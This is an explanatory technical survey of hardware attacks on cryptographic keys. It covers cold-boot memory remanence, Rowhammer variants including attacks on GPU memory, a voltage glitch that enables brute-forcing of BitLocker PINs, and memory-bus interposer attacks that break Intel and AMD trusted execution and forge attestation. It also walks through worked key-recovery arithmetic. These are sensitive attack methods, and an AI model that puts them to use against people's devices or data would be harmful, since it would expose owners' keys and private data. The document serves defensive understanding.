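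Noise and shielding don't always multiply each other's effect. If a noise generator is inside the same metal box as the device, the box weakens the noise and the signal equally. The box makes the attack harder only once the signal is so weak that noise from outside, such as from the attacker's own receiver, becomes the main source of interference.

Changing the key limits how many traces an attacker can collect for it, but doesn't change how many the attack needs. If the correlation is 0.1 and the owner changes the key every 10,000 uses, the attacker can still collect more than three times as many traces as needed. If shielding lowers the correlation to 0.01, 10,000 traces are nearly useless, because the right guess for a byte would typically rank behind about 60 of the 255 wrong ones. So shielding too weak to protect a permanent key may be good enough for one that changes often.

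Some keys, such as the one that proves a token's identity, have to last for years. For RSA, Kocher suggested a way to get some of the benefit without replacing the key. Adding a random multiple of a secret number, φ(*n*), to the exponent doesn't change the result of the calculation, but the device works through a different string of bits each time, so an attacker can't average over many traces.

Changing a secret value often protects it only if a single trace contains too little information to identify its bits. The Infineon chip used a new nonce for every signature, but the leak from one calculation was still enough.

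## Can a key be read from memory chips?

A power trace contains only a faint signal that depends on the key, but a computer's memory often contains the key itself. A program that encrypts a disk, for example, must keep the key in DRAM while the disk is in use. Normally only that program and the operating system can read it. Researchers have got around this restriction by reading the charge left in memory cells after the power goes off, and by making neighbouring rows of cells disturb each other. They have also extracted a key from flash memory, which keeps its contents without power, by briefly cutting the chip's supply voltage.

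### Charge that outlasts the power

Computers refresh DRAM often enough to preserve the data in even the leakiest cells, but most cells hold their charge for much longer than the refresh interval. In *Lest We Remember*, Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008) measured how long data lasted without refresh on six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled the memory with a random pattern, cut the power, waited, and counted the wrong bits. An error rate of 50 per cent means nothing is left, because half the bits would match by chance.

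At normal operating temperatures, the fastest computer lost everything in about 2.5 seconds. The paper says the slowest took 35 seconds on average, but its own measurements show one machine with only 41 per cent of its bits wrong after a minute, so some information lasted longer. The researchers then cooled the chips to about −50 °C by spraying them from an upside-down can of air duster:

| Computer | Time without power | Wrong bits, operating temperature | Wrong bits, −50 °C |
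|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1 minute | 41% | none |
| 2001 | 10 minutes | 50% | 0.000036% |
| 2003 | 6 minutes | 42% | 0.00144% |
| 2006 | 80 seconds | 50% | 0.18% |

A module in liquid nitrogen had only 0.17 per cent of its bits wrong after an hour outside the computer.

In the simplest version of this "cold-boot" attack, the attacker restarts the computer and runs a tiny program that copies the memory. Some computers wipe their memory when they start, which stops that version. But an attacker who cools the modules first has time to move them to another computer that doesn't wipe them.

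### Finding and repairing the key

A copy of one gigabyte of memory has about 270 million places where an AES key could start. An attacker could try the 128 bits at each place as a key, but a single wrong bit in the copy would make the correct key fail.

Halderman and colleagues instead searched for data that programs derive from the key. AES works in rounds, each with its own 16-byte round key. To save time, programs usually compute all eleven round keys in advance and store them in a 176-byte block called the key schedule. The first 16 bytes are the key itself, and a fixed rule determines the other 160 from the bytes before them. The search program treats every position in memory as the possible start of a key schedule and counts the bits that break the rule. In random data, about 640 of the 1,280 derived bits would break it. In a real key schedule with 1 per cent of its bits wrong, only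 about 50 would, so the two are easy to distinguish.

The same redundancy helps to repair the key. Each cell also decays in a predictable direction, to 0 or to 1 depending on its wiring. Where cells decay to 0, nearly every surviving 1 is correct. With 15 per cent of the ones lost, Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct a 128-bit AES key in a fraction of a second, and with 30 per cent lost they recovered about half of the keys within 30 seconds. They also repaired RSA keys, using the fact that the product of the two secret primes is public. *Recovering AES Keys with a Deep Cold Boot Attack* (2021) applies deep learning to the same problem.

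The researchers used these methods to defeat five disk encryption systems, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. Their automated attack on BitLocker took about 25 minutes on a laptop with two gigabytes of memory. In its default mode, BitLocker loaded the disk's key as the computer started, before anyone logged in, so the attack worked even on a laptop that had been off for weeks.

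Memory cells that store the same value for a long time can develop permanent traces of it. To prevent this, the Linux program Loop-AES kept two copies of each key schedule, one with every bit inverted, and regularly swapped them. But the second copy made the keys easier for an attacker to identify and repair.

To protect a key that isn't in use, Halderman and colleagues suggest filling a large block of memory with random data *R* and storing only *K* ⊕ *H*(*R*), where *K* is the key and *H*(*R*) is a fingerprint of the data. One wrong bit in *R* changes the whole fingerprint, so an attacker has to work out exactly which bits decayed. If the block has *B* bits and *d* have decayed, the number of possibilities is roughly the number of ways to choose *d* items from *B*/2 + *d*. For a one-kilobyte block with 0.18 per cent of its bits wrong, *d* is about 15 and there are about 2^140 possibilities,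 more than there are AES-128 keys. But an attacker who gets a perfect copy doesn't need to search, and the 1999 machine yielded one after a minute at −50 °C.

### Cold-boot attacks on current memory

Newer memory generally loses its contents faster. 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) reports tests of twelve DDR4 and DDR5 modules, the two most recent generations of ordinary memory, at about 18 °C. Most had no useful data left after about three seconds, and all three desktop DDR5 modules lost everything immediately. The exception was a four-gigabyte Kingston DDR4 module, which had 6 per cent of its bits wrong after 20 seconds and kept traces of data for two minutes. An eight-gigabyte module from the same product line lost its data almost immediately, so brand is not a reliable guide to how long a module keeps its data.

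3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends waiting two minutes after a shutdown before leaving a computer unattended. That is sensible for a computer that is off, but a sleeping laptop keeps refreshing its memory, so a thief can cool the chips before cutting the power. 3mdeb didn't cool any modules and ran each series only once, so its results don't show how well current memory resists that attack. Attackers can also target data other than keys. The survey *Memory Under Siege* (2025) cites work that recovered machine learning models from DRAM under controlled temperatures.

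Keys can be stored in memory inside the processor instead of in DRAM, but that memory has a similar weakness. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes Volt Boot, an attack that exploits the separate power supplies of different parts of a chip. The attacker keeps the on-chip memory powered while the rest of the chip restarts, so the memory keeps its data without being cooled.

A better defence against cold-boot attacks is to encrypt everything in DRAM with a key that stays in the processor. Many computers already scramble the data they send to memory, partly for electrical reasons. *Dataplant* (2019) reports that scrambling has proved insecure against cold-boot attacks, while encryption is effective.

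In 2026, some owners of consumer AMD processors discovered that TSME (Transparent Secure Memory Encryption), AMD's version of memory encryption, had stopped working. Ben Kilpatrick, a Linux hobbyist, ran a security check in April on a computer with a Ryzen 7 9700X processor. The check showed encrypted memory as "not supported", although TSME was still turned on in the computer's settings. Jacobs reports in *AMD quietly disabled RAM encryption on some Ryzen CPUs* that MSI, which made the motherboard, traced the change to an AMD firmware update. Older firmware had supported TSME on the same consumer chips, and AMD's Pro chips still had it.

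AMD said that TSME was a feature of its Pro processors only, but one of its engineers had written in 2020 that a consumer Ryzen 3700X should support it. *AMD will reinstate memory encryption on Ryzen 9000 CPUs* reports that AMD then told Tom's Hardware it would restore the option in July. Tom's Hardware's *Asus beta BIOS updates restore Ryzen 9000 memory encryption* describes the first test versions.

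Few desktop owners need to worry about thieves chilling their memory chips with air duster, so losing the protection probably mattered little to most of them. AMD says an update removed the option, but on Kilpatrick's computer the option was still there and did nothing. That is more troubling, because an owner who relied on the setting would have had no reason to check whether it worked.

### Rowhammer

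A cold-boot attack requires physical access to the computer, but an ordinary program can carry out a Rowhammer attack. The program reads the same few rows of DRAM hundreds of thousands of times between refreshes, which disturbs the adjacent rows until some of their bits flip. Kim and colleagues reported in 2014 that this happened in 110 of the 129 modules they tested.

Flipping a bit can bypass the protection on a key, although the flip itself doesn't reveal the key. The operating system keeps page tables, which list the parts of physical memory that each program may use. If a flip changes an entry so that it points to a page table, the attacker's program can edit that table to give itself access to all of the memory and read any key stored there.

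Memory makers responded with target row refresh, in which the chip looks for rows that a program accesses unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google got past this defence on DDR5 with an attack called Phoenix. The attack has to stay in step with the chip's refreshes for long periods, and it corrects itself when it falls out of step. SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5* says that it worked on 15 devices from SK Hynix, the largest DRAM maker, and gave the attacker full control of a computer in under two minutes. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls this the first such takeover of a standard DDR5 desktop. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* lists stealing a private key from memory among the uses the researchers proposed.

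Phoenix shows that moving to newer memory doesn't guarantee protection against Rowhammer, even though newer memory often resists cold-boot attacks better. All 15 devices came from one manufacturer, so the result doesn't establish that every DDR5 module is vulnerable. The ETH team found that tripling the memory's refresh rate stopped Phoenix on their test system but slowed the system by about 8 per cent.

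### Reading bits with RAMBleed

Kwong, Genkin, Gruss and Yarom found a way to read secrets through Rowhammer without changing anyone else's data. Their 2019 attack, RAMBleed, works because a cell is more likely to flip when the cells directly above and below it hold the opposite value.

The attacker first looks for cells in their own memory that flip easily, then gets copies of the victim's secret placed in the rows on either side. If an attacker's cell holding a 1 flips after hammering, the neighbouring secret bit is probably 0, and if it doesn't flip, the secret bit is probably 1. The attacker reads only their own memory, so the operating system has no forbidden access to block.

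The researchers used this to steal a 2048-bit RSA key from OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. They read about 0.3 bits a second, or a thousand bits in nearly an hour, with 82 per cent accuracy. They didn't need to read every bit. The numbers in a stored RSA key depend on each other, so the researchers could work out the rest with a repair method similar to the one for decayed memory.

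### Graphics memory

AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated GPUHammer, a Rowhammer attack on the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000 workstation card. Flipping a single bit in an image recognition model's weights reduced its accuracy from about 80 per cent to less than 1 per cent, but this doesn't let an attacker steal the model.

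GPUBreach, which Toronto researchers published in 2026, goes further by flipping bits in the GPU's own page tables. A program without special privileges can then read and write other programs' data in the GPU's memory. The researchers extracted keys from NVIDIA's cuPQC encryption library while it was running. By also exploiting errors in NVIDIA's driver, they took control of the whole computer. An attacker with this access to GPU memory could copy model weights as well as damage them.

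The attacker has to run a program on the same GPU as the victim, which an operator can prevent by not sharing GPUs between customers. The largest AI models mostly run on GPUs with a different kind of memory, HBM, so results for GDDR6 don't show how vulnerable those GPUs are.

### How far error correction helps

Servers commonly use error-correcting memory, which stores extra bits alongside the data. A typical design adds 8 bits to every 64, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits in the same group can go unnoticed or lead to a false correction.

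Three flips in one group are much rarer than two. If each bit had a one in 10,000 chance of flipping, independently of the others, a group would have two flips about 430 times as often as three. Since detecting two flips usually stops the program or the whole computer, an attacker who hammered at random would probably cause many crashes before succeeding.

Cojocaru and colleagues showed in 2019 that a read takes measurably longer when the memory has to correct an error, so attackers don't have to hammer at random. They can use the delay to find vulnerable bits one at a time, while the memory corrects each flip, and then flip three together.

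RAMBleed gets past error correction more directly. The attacker only needs to know whether a bit flipped, and the delay while the memory corrects the bit reveals that. Error correction therefore protects the accuracy of data better than its secrecy. DDR5 chips also have some correction built in, but it didn't stop Phoenix. Turning on error correction on the A6000 corrects GPUHammer's single-bit flips, but it slows the card and reduces its usable memory. The GPUBreach paper recommends turning it on but warns that it can't correct several flips at once. Many consumer cards don't offer error correction.

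### A voltage glitch and a disk PIN

A six-digit PIN has only a million possible values, so it can protect a disk only if something limits guessing. On a Windows computer, the TPM does this. This security component releases the disk's key when it receives the right PIN, but after 32 wrong guesses it allows only one more every ten minutes by default. Trying a million PINs at that pace would take 19 years.

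In most recent computers, the TPM is a program in a protected part of the processor, and it stores its records, including the number of wrong guesses, in a flash chip on the motherboard. The records are encrypted, so a thief can't edit them, but he could copy them before guessing and then put the old copy back. To prevent this, some flash chips contain a counter that is only supposed to go up. The processor increases it whenever the records change, so an old copy no longer matches. The flash chip signs each counter reading with a secret key it shares with the processor.

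Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026), in *Hello Again*, found ways around this protection. The researchers, at the Technical University of Berlin, placed an interposer built around a $5 microcontroller between the processor and the flash chip. The flaws they found are in different products:

| Product | Flaw | What it allows | Possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winbond flash chips | A voltage glitch makes the chip output its signing key | Forged counter readings | A new chip design |
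| AMD processors using a counter chip | The processor doesn't check that the counter went up | An interposer can block the increase, whoever made the chip | A firmware update |
| Two AMD desktops without a counter chip | The processor accepts old records | A thief can restore a copy with an ordinary flash programmer | Some form of protection against old copies |
| Intel processors using a counter chip | The signing key is the same each time the computer starts | A key leaked once from a Winbond chip stays useful | A new random key at each start |

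Winbond's chips seem to calculate the signing key in the same small area of memory they send replies from. The chip normally clears this memory before replying, but a well-timed drop in voltage apparently prevents that, and the next reply contains the key. This takes about a second. Intel's flaw is harmless unless a flash chip leaks its key, and the researchers agree with Intel that it is a weakness, not a vulnerability.

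The researchers used the Winbond flaw on an Intel laptop with BitLocker, resetting the count of wrong guesses at every restart. They could then enter about 34 PINs a minute. On an AMD laptop, they blocked the counter's increases and attacked Windows Hello, which unlocks Windows after it has started. This was slower, at about four PINs a minute, because Windows itself allows only five guesses per restart. These rates give the following times to try every PIN:

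| Digits | One guess every ten minutes | Windows Hello, with the attack | BitLocker, with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69 days | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 | 19 years | 168 days | 20 days |
| 8 | 1,903 years | 46 years | 6 years |

On average, a thief would find a random PIN in half the time. The researchers calculated these figures from runs of 236 guesses that started just below the right PIN, so nobody has yet run the attack for 20 days. But the calculation is simple, and a thief with a stolen laptop has plenty of time.

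The signing key doesn't decrypt anything, and the thief still has to guess the PIN, so a longer PIN is an effective defence. Trying every six-character combination of letters and digits would take about 120 years at the BitLocker rate.

The hardware is harder to fix. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs*, the Winbond flaw can be fixed only by replacing the flash chip. Even that may not be possible on an existing computer. When the flash chip in the researchers' Framework laptop failed, they couldn't replace it, because the processor accepted only the original chip's secret. Werling and colleagues suggest that Intel return to its older protection inside the processor, which withstood their simple attempts to restore old records. AMD seems to have no such alternative. At publication, none of the companies had committed to fixing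 the underlying flaws, though Microsoft planned to raise its recommended minimum PIN length for Windows Hello from four digits to six.

### Radio emissions from DRAM

DRAM also gives off radio signals that change with its activity. In 2020, Zhenkai Zhang and colleagues used these signals to detect Rowhammer attacks, because repeated access to the same rows produces a recognisable pattern. Such measurements show how a program uses memory but not the values stored there. No published experiment appears to have recovered a cryptographic key from DRAM's radio signals.

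Averaging many traces, which works well against processors, is difficult here. Dozens of data wires switch at the same time, often carrying scrambled data. A key in constant use also rarely crosses those wires, because it usually stays in the processor's cache. If the correlation were 0.001, an attacker would need about 28 million traces, and collecting them would take 53 years if the key crossed the wires once a minute. An attacker who can open the computer avoids the problem by fitting an interposer, which reads the wires directly.

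## Does encrypting memory protect the key?

An interposer on an encrypted memory module records only ciphertext, so the key no longer crosses the wires in readable form. But the encryption in today's server processors still reveals patterns to anyone who records it for long enough, and it doesn't detect when old data is put back in place of new. Researchers have used both weaknesses to defeat the protection on current Intel machines, and the patterns to steal keys from AMD machines.

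### What memory encryption was for

*Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) lists three ways to steal data from main memory: cold-boot attacks, monitoring the wires between memory and the processor, and plugging in a device that reads memory without going through the processor. Encryption works very well against an attacker who can read the memory only once, such as a thief who freezes a memory module and carries it off.

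The paper examined whether encryption would also stop an attacker who changes the memory. If it did, chip makers could avoid the expense of checking for changes. AMD had announced memory encryption but wasn't selling it yet, so the researchers imitated it in software. They then mounted a fault attack on GnuPG while it produced an RSA signature, and recovered the private key. An attacker who alters ciphertext can't choose what it will decrypt to, but corrupted data is enough to cause a fault.

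A wrong RSA signature can reveal the private key because programs usually compute a signature *s* in two parts, one for each of the secret primes *p* and *q*. If an error spoils only the part for *q*, then *s*^*e* − *m* is still a multiple of *p* but no longer a multiple of *q*. The largest number that divides both *s*^*e* − *m* and the public number *n* is then *p*, and Euclid's algorithm finds it almost instantly.

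### What larger memory cost

Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, did check memory for tampering. It kept a counter for each block of memory, increased it with every write, and mixed it into the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertexts. It also stored a tag with each block, a short value computed from the data with a secret key, which exposed any alteration. Finally, it guaranteed freshness, meaning that data read from memory was the version last written. Tags alone can't guarantee freshness, because an attacker can put back an old block with its old tag, and the two still match.

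To guarantee freshness, the processor has to store something where the attacker can't reach it. Keeping all the counters on the chip would do this, but they take up too much space. If memory consists of 64-byte blocks and each counter takes up eight bytes, 512 MB of memory needs 64 MB of counters, and a terabyte needs 128 GB, far more than any processor can hold.

Designers therefore leave the counters in ordinary memory and arrange them in a tree. Eight counters fill one block, which has its own tag and a counter one level up, and this repeats up to a single block that stays inside the chip. An attacker who restores old data must also restore its old counter, then the counter above that, and eventually a counter inside the chip, which the attacker can't reach. With eight counters to a block, 512 MB needs eight levels and a terabyte needs twelve. The processor can keep recently checked counters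 in its cache and stop checking when it reaches one of them, but with a larger memory, the counter it needs is less likely to be in the cache.

When Intel moved SGX to servers, it raised the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB and gave up these guarantees. Chuang and colleagues describe the change as a step back. The Battering RAM researchers say that both Intel and AMD left out freshness checks so that they could protect more memory (The Hacker News, 2025).

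That was a reasonable trade for a customer who worried about other people's software. Very few serious programs fit in 512 MB, and a TEE can't protect a program it can't hold. The processor could also stop other software from reading or writing the protected memory, so counters and tags seemed to matter only against someone with physical access, whom the manufacturers had excluded from their threat models.

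### Equal data, equal ciphertext

Without counters, memory encryption becomes deterministic, which means that the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. AMD's version derives a number *T* from the address and computes

*C* = *E*(*P* ⊕ *T*) ⊕ *T*,

where *P* is a 16-byte piece of data, *E* is AES encryption with the secret key and *C* is the ciphertext. Because *T* changes from one address to the next, the same data in two places produces two different ciphertexts, as Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025), in *Heracles*, explain. Someone with a single copy of the memory therefore can't look for repeats. But nothing in the formula changes over time.

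Suppose a program stores the answer to a yes-or-no question at one address and updates it every second. A watcher sees only two ciphertexts, say 4A and D7 (real ones are much longer), and can tell when the answer changes. If the watcher learns from another source what the answer was at one moment, they can read every past and future answer at that address without breaking AES or learning the encryption key.

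An attacker who controls the hypervisor could once do this without hardware, because the hypervisor could read the ciphertext. In a 2025 thesis, Wilke showed that watching deterministic ciphertexts for changes reveals information about the data. *Heracles*, another software attack, uses the hypervisor's ability to move a virtual machine's encrypted memory to different addresses. AMD's newest server chips can hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor, an option called ciphertext hiding. This doesn't stop an interposer, because the ciphertext still travels to the memory module.

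### How TEE.fail recovers a one-time secret

The TEE.fail attack, published by Chuang and colleagues, applies this to digital signatures. It targets ECDSA, the signature method that the Infineon chip used. Every ECDSA signature needs a new secret nonce *k*.

To sign, a program has to multiply a public point *G* on an elliptic curve by *k*, which means adding *k* copies of *G* together under the curve's rule for addition. Adding them one at a time would take far too long, so the program first fills a table with multiples of *G* and then works through *k* a few bits at a time. If each group of bits, called a window, is four bits long, the table has 16 entries, from 0*G* to 15*G*. At each window, the program multiplies its running total by 16 and adds the entry for those four bits. For example, if *k* were 178, or 10110010 in binary, the windows would be 1011 (11) and 0010 (2). The program would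 start with 11*G*, multiply by 16 to get 176*G*, and add 2*G* to get 178*G*. A 256-bit nonce has 64 windows, so it needs 64 lookups.

A careless program would read only the entry it needs, and the address would reveal the four bits. Constant-time code reads all 16 entries at every lookup and uses masks to keep the right one, so the addresses are the same for every nonce. But the chosen entry then goes into a working copy, and if the copy reaches memory, an interposer sees its ciphertext. Here are the first four lookups for an invented nonce, with invented ciphertexts:

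| Window | Bits of *k* | Entry used | Ciphertext on the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1011 | 11*G* | 7C |
| 2 | 0010 | 2*G* | E1 |
| 3 | 1011 | 11*G* | 7C |
| 4 | 0110 | 6*G* | 35 |

The attacker sees only the last column, which shows that the first and third windows are equal. To learn their values, the attacker needs a dictionary that pairs each ciphertext with its table entry. Chuang and colleagues build one from the ciphertexts of the table, whose contents are not secret. Each match then reveals four bits, and 64 matches reveal all 256.

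Because the encryption depends on the address, an attacker can compare two ciphertexts only if they belong to the same address. The toy example assumes that the attacker has arranged this, which is plausible for someone who controls the operating system and so can influence where data are stored.

The dictionary makes the attack quick, but the repeated ciphertexts alone would nearly be enough. Without the dictionary, an attacker would have to match 16 different ciphertexts to 16 possible values, which can be done in 16 × 15 × 14 × … × 1 ways, or about 2.1 × 10^13. If a processor core could test 20,000 pairings a second against the public key, a thousand cores would test them all in 12 days. The attacker can also miss some lookups and still recover the key. Eight missing windows leave 16^8 possibilities, about 4.3 billion, the same number that Roche had to search in his attack on the Infineon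 chip.

Adding a random multiple of *n*, the public constant in the signature equation, to the nonce *k* doesn't help here. Kocher suggested a similar defense for RSA exponents. An interposer reads digital signals with hardly any noise, so the attacker can read every window of the disguised number, divide it by *n* and keep the remainder, which is *k*.

### From the one-time secret to the signing key

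The attacker can then calculate the signing key from the nonce, as Roche did with the Infineon chip. The signature equation is

*s* = (*h* + *x* × *r*) / *k* mod *n*.

Publishing signatures is normally safe because this equation has two unknowns, the nonce *k* and the signing key *x*. An attacker who learns *k* can compute *x* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) / *r* mod *n*.

As an example with small numbers, suppose *n* = 101, *x* = 37, *h* = 50 and *r* = 20, and the nonce is 11, the value of the first window above. (In a real signature, *r* comes from the point *kG*.) The signer computes *h* + *x* × *r* = 790, which leaves remainder 83 when divided by 101. Dividing by 11 means multiplying by 46, because 11 × 46 = 506, which leaves remainder 1. Since 83 × 46 = 3,818 leaves remainder 81, the signature is *r* = 20, *s* = 81.

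An attacker who has read the nonce computes *s* × *k* − *h* = 891 − 50 = 841, which leaves remainder 33. Dividing by 20 means multiplying by 96, for the same reason as before, and 33 × 96 = 3,168 leaves remainder 37, which is the signing key. With it, the attacker can sign anything. With real 256-bit numbers, a computer does this calculation in a fraction of a millisecond.

### What the researchers achieved

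Chuang and colleagues extracted an Intel attestation key by observing only one signing operation, whereas the power attacks on AES described earlier need thousands of traces even under good conditions.

The $170,000 estimate that they undercut with less than $1,000 of equipment comes from Lee and colleagues' *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2019), which used commercial laboratory analysers. SGX doesn't encrypt the addresses sent to memory, and that attack observed them. So even the original SGX, with its counters, tags and tree, exposed the pattern of memory accesses, and programmers had to make sure that the pattern revealed nothing.

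The researchers needed control of the server's software, as well as physical access, to make up for the limits of their cheap equipment. Intel requires a server to have at least eight memory modules, with two channels each, to use SGX or TDX (its newer TEE for whole virtual machines). The interposer can monitor only one of those sixteen channels. But the operating system decides where data go, so the researchers could use it to put the data they wanted on the monitored channel. They could also pause the protected program at the right moments.

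SGX and TDX both depend on a single Intel-signed program on each server. The program holds a key that Intel has certified and uses it to certify a second key, which signs the attestation reports that customers check. The researchers extracted the first key from a machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, so they could certify a signing key of their own.

Chuang and colleagues broke Secret Network by taking a key from the network's enclave without using the machine's certified key, so guarding Intel's own program more carefully wouldn't have stopped them. Any program that computes with a secret in deterministically encrypted memory may leak it in a similar way.

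### Forged and borrowed attestations

A stolen attestation key does more damage than most other stolen keys. The researchers could use it to sign a false report that any software they chose was running with full SGX or TDX protection, when the real software was running on an ordinary, unprotected machine. They no longer needed the machine the key came from. A customer who checked the signature would find it valid and send over the data, with no way to tell that the report was false.

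A customer who wants to run an AI model privately usually needs a second attestation, because most of the computation runs on a GPU. Nvidia's TEE for GPUs, called Confidential Computing, lets a GPU sign a statement that it is genuine and in its protected mode. That statement alone shows only that a protected GPU exists somewhere. To know that the GPU belongs to the computer doing the job, the customer has to trust that computer's software, which the Intel attestation is supposed to verify.

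Chuang and colleagues used dstack, a Phala Network toolkit that helps programmers move existing software into TDX, to demonstrate the problem. After forging the Intel report, they presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and it passed. They didn't break the Nvidia GPU's encryption or steal a key from it. The attestation was genuine, but it described a GPU that the customer's work never reached.

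They then broke two services that rely on dstack. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, interactive documents that programmers use to analyse data and build AI models. The other is a front end for a large language model, the part of a chat service that users type into. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running without any TEE protection. A dishonest operator of such a service could read every prompt and answer while users saw a valid attestation that their data was private. The same trick could work against the owner of a valuable model, who might check the attestations and then send the weights to a machine whose operator can save them.

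Replacing a stolen key is possible in principle, since each key belongs to a particular processor, but someone has to notice the theft first. Schneier says the purpose of TEEs is to separate who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. A forged attestation removes this separation without the knowledge of those who secure the chip or control the data.

### Reading memory and changing it

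TEE.fail followed two related attacks on older DDR4 memory. One was WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, which worked in much the same way. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack extracted SGX's attestation key with second-hand equipment that cost less than $1,000. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that the later move to DDR5 was critical because Intel's TDX and AMD's ciphertext hiding are on newer machines, which WireTap couldn't attack.

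Battering RAM actively interferes with the memory by making two addresses refer to the same memory cells, so that whoever controls one address can capture or replace the ciphertext stored at the other. Intel and AMD processors check for such duplicates when the computer starts, but Battering RAM introduces the duplicate only after this check. KU Leuven (2025) warns that data centre maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace.

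DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which blocks that method. For about a year, the only known interposer attacks on DDR5 were passive ones such as TEE.fail. They also had to slow the memory down so that old laboratory equipment could keep up, and an alert customer might notice the slowdown. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presented a device that runs at full speed and makes selected writes disappear. Its parts cost $159, not counting assembly or research.

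The processor sends new data to memory, but the memory module discards it, and the processor does not detect the loss. When the processor later reads that address, it gets the previous contents, which decrypt correctly because they were valid when written. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. An attacker who can't read the notebook can still stop somebody from adding a line, and the next reader can't tell that the line is missing.

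Dropping a write to memory is dangerous even though it doesn't directly reveal anything to the attacker. Suppose a protected program stores a bank balance of $1,000, then records a payment and writes $0. If the attacker drops the second write, memory still holds the $1,000 balance, correctly encrypted. In practice, an attacker can do more by dropping writes to the tables that control access to memory.

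| Attack | Memory | What the device does | Cost of equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Reads ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Makes two addresses share the same cells | Under $50 |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Reads ciphertext | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Makes writes disappear | $159 |

All four attacks assume that the attacker also controls the server's software. DDRop requires a single short visit to the server, and the attacker can do the rest through software.

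### Effects on Intel

Attacks on encrypted memory have affected Intel the most. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted its attestation keys, and Intel lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors among the DDR5 platforms TEE.fail covers. Battering RAM could read and write SGX-protected memory at will.

DDRop defeats TDX through the page tables that control each virtual machine's access to memory. Trusted firmware manages these tables, and the hypervisor can't edit them. When the firmware sets up a new table, it first fills the table with empty entries. DDRop discards those writes, so the table keeps the memory's old contents, which the attacker has prepared in advance. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any address in the server's memory.

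The attacker's next step depends on which of two modes the server uses. In the default mode, which Intel calls logical integrity, the attacker can corrupt the private records of a victim virtual machine. One of those records contains the setting for debug mode, which allows the hypervisor to read the machine's memory. The attacker doesn't have the victim's encryption key, so anything written there decrypts to random bits, but a random bit has a 50 per cent chance of turning debug mode on. The chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds is 94 per cent. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in readable form and restore the original ciphertext, and the victim keeps running with its attestation unchanged.

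The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a tag to each block of memory. It detects changes made with the wrong encryption key, so it protects other people's virtual machines from this kind of damage. But it doesn't stop attackers from changing records that belong to their own virtual machine, because those changes use the right key. De Meulemeester and colleagues started a virtual machine with software of their choice, then replaced the fingerprint TDX had taken of it with that of a trusted program. TDX then signed a report containing the false fingerprint.

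If an attacker stole a key with TEE.fail, Intel could stop accepting it once someone discovered the theft. That remedy doesn't work against DDRop's forgery, because the key never leaks and a genuine chip signs the false statement with its own key.

According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system; earlier interposer attacks could only read from it.

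### Effects on AMD

On AMD's newest server chips, with ciphertext hiding switched on, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a protected virtual machine. They succeeded even though OpenSSL's signing code was constant-time. This is serious for any customer whose virtual machine signs anything, but the keys exposed were the customer's, not AMD's attestation key. AMD's chips sign their attestation reports in a separate security processor. The attestation key that TEE.fail stole was Intel's.

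AMD acknowledged that physical memory aliasing, the method behind Battering RAM, could compromise the confidentiality and integrity of protected virtual machines. DDRop also affects AMD, because AMD's encryption has no freshness check either, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the impact there as more limited. The full takeover and forged attestation were on Intel's TDX.

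Two attacks from 2026 achieved similar results on AMD chips without an interposer, so we can't conclude that AMD's design is safer overall. AMD's protection depends on a table that records who owns each page of memory, which the security processor must set up when the server starts. In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, in which malicious start-up software changes the chip's internal routing of data so that the security processor's writes to the table never reach it. The chip then reports that the protection is on when it isn't. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* says that the attack worked every time and let the hypervisor read protected memory and forge attestation reports.

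XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a second attack of this type. The attack sends the security processor's reads as well as its writes to a device the attacker controls, so the chip's own checks succeed even though the real table has not been prepared.

AMD treated Fabricked as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for three generations of chips. These updates were possible because firmware can change how a chip sets up its routing, though not how it encrypts memory.

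### What would close the gaps

Each weakness has a known remedy, and the original SGX used all of them. The table shows how much extra memory the remedies would need for a terabyte of data in a simple design, with eight bytes for each counter or tag. The figures are calculated from the sizes above, not taken from manufacturers' estimates, and a better design could reduce them.

| Gap | Hardware change | Attacks it would stop | Extra memory per terabyte | Extra work |
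|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphertexts repeat | A counter for every block | WireTap, TEE.fail | 128 GB | One more read when the counter isn't in the cache |
| Altered data go unnoticed | A tag for every block | Damage to other virtual machines' data | 128 GB | Computing and checking the tag |
| Old data pass as new | A tree above the counters, with its top on the chip | Replays, including DDRop's dropped writes | 18 GB | Up to 11 more reads in the worst case |

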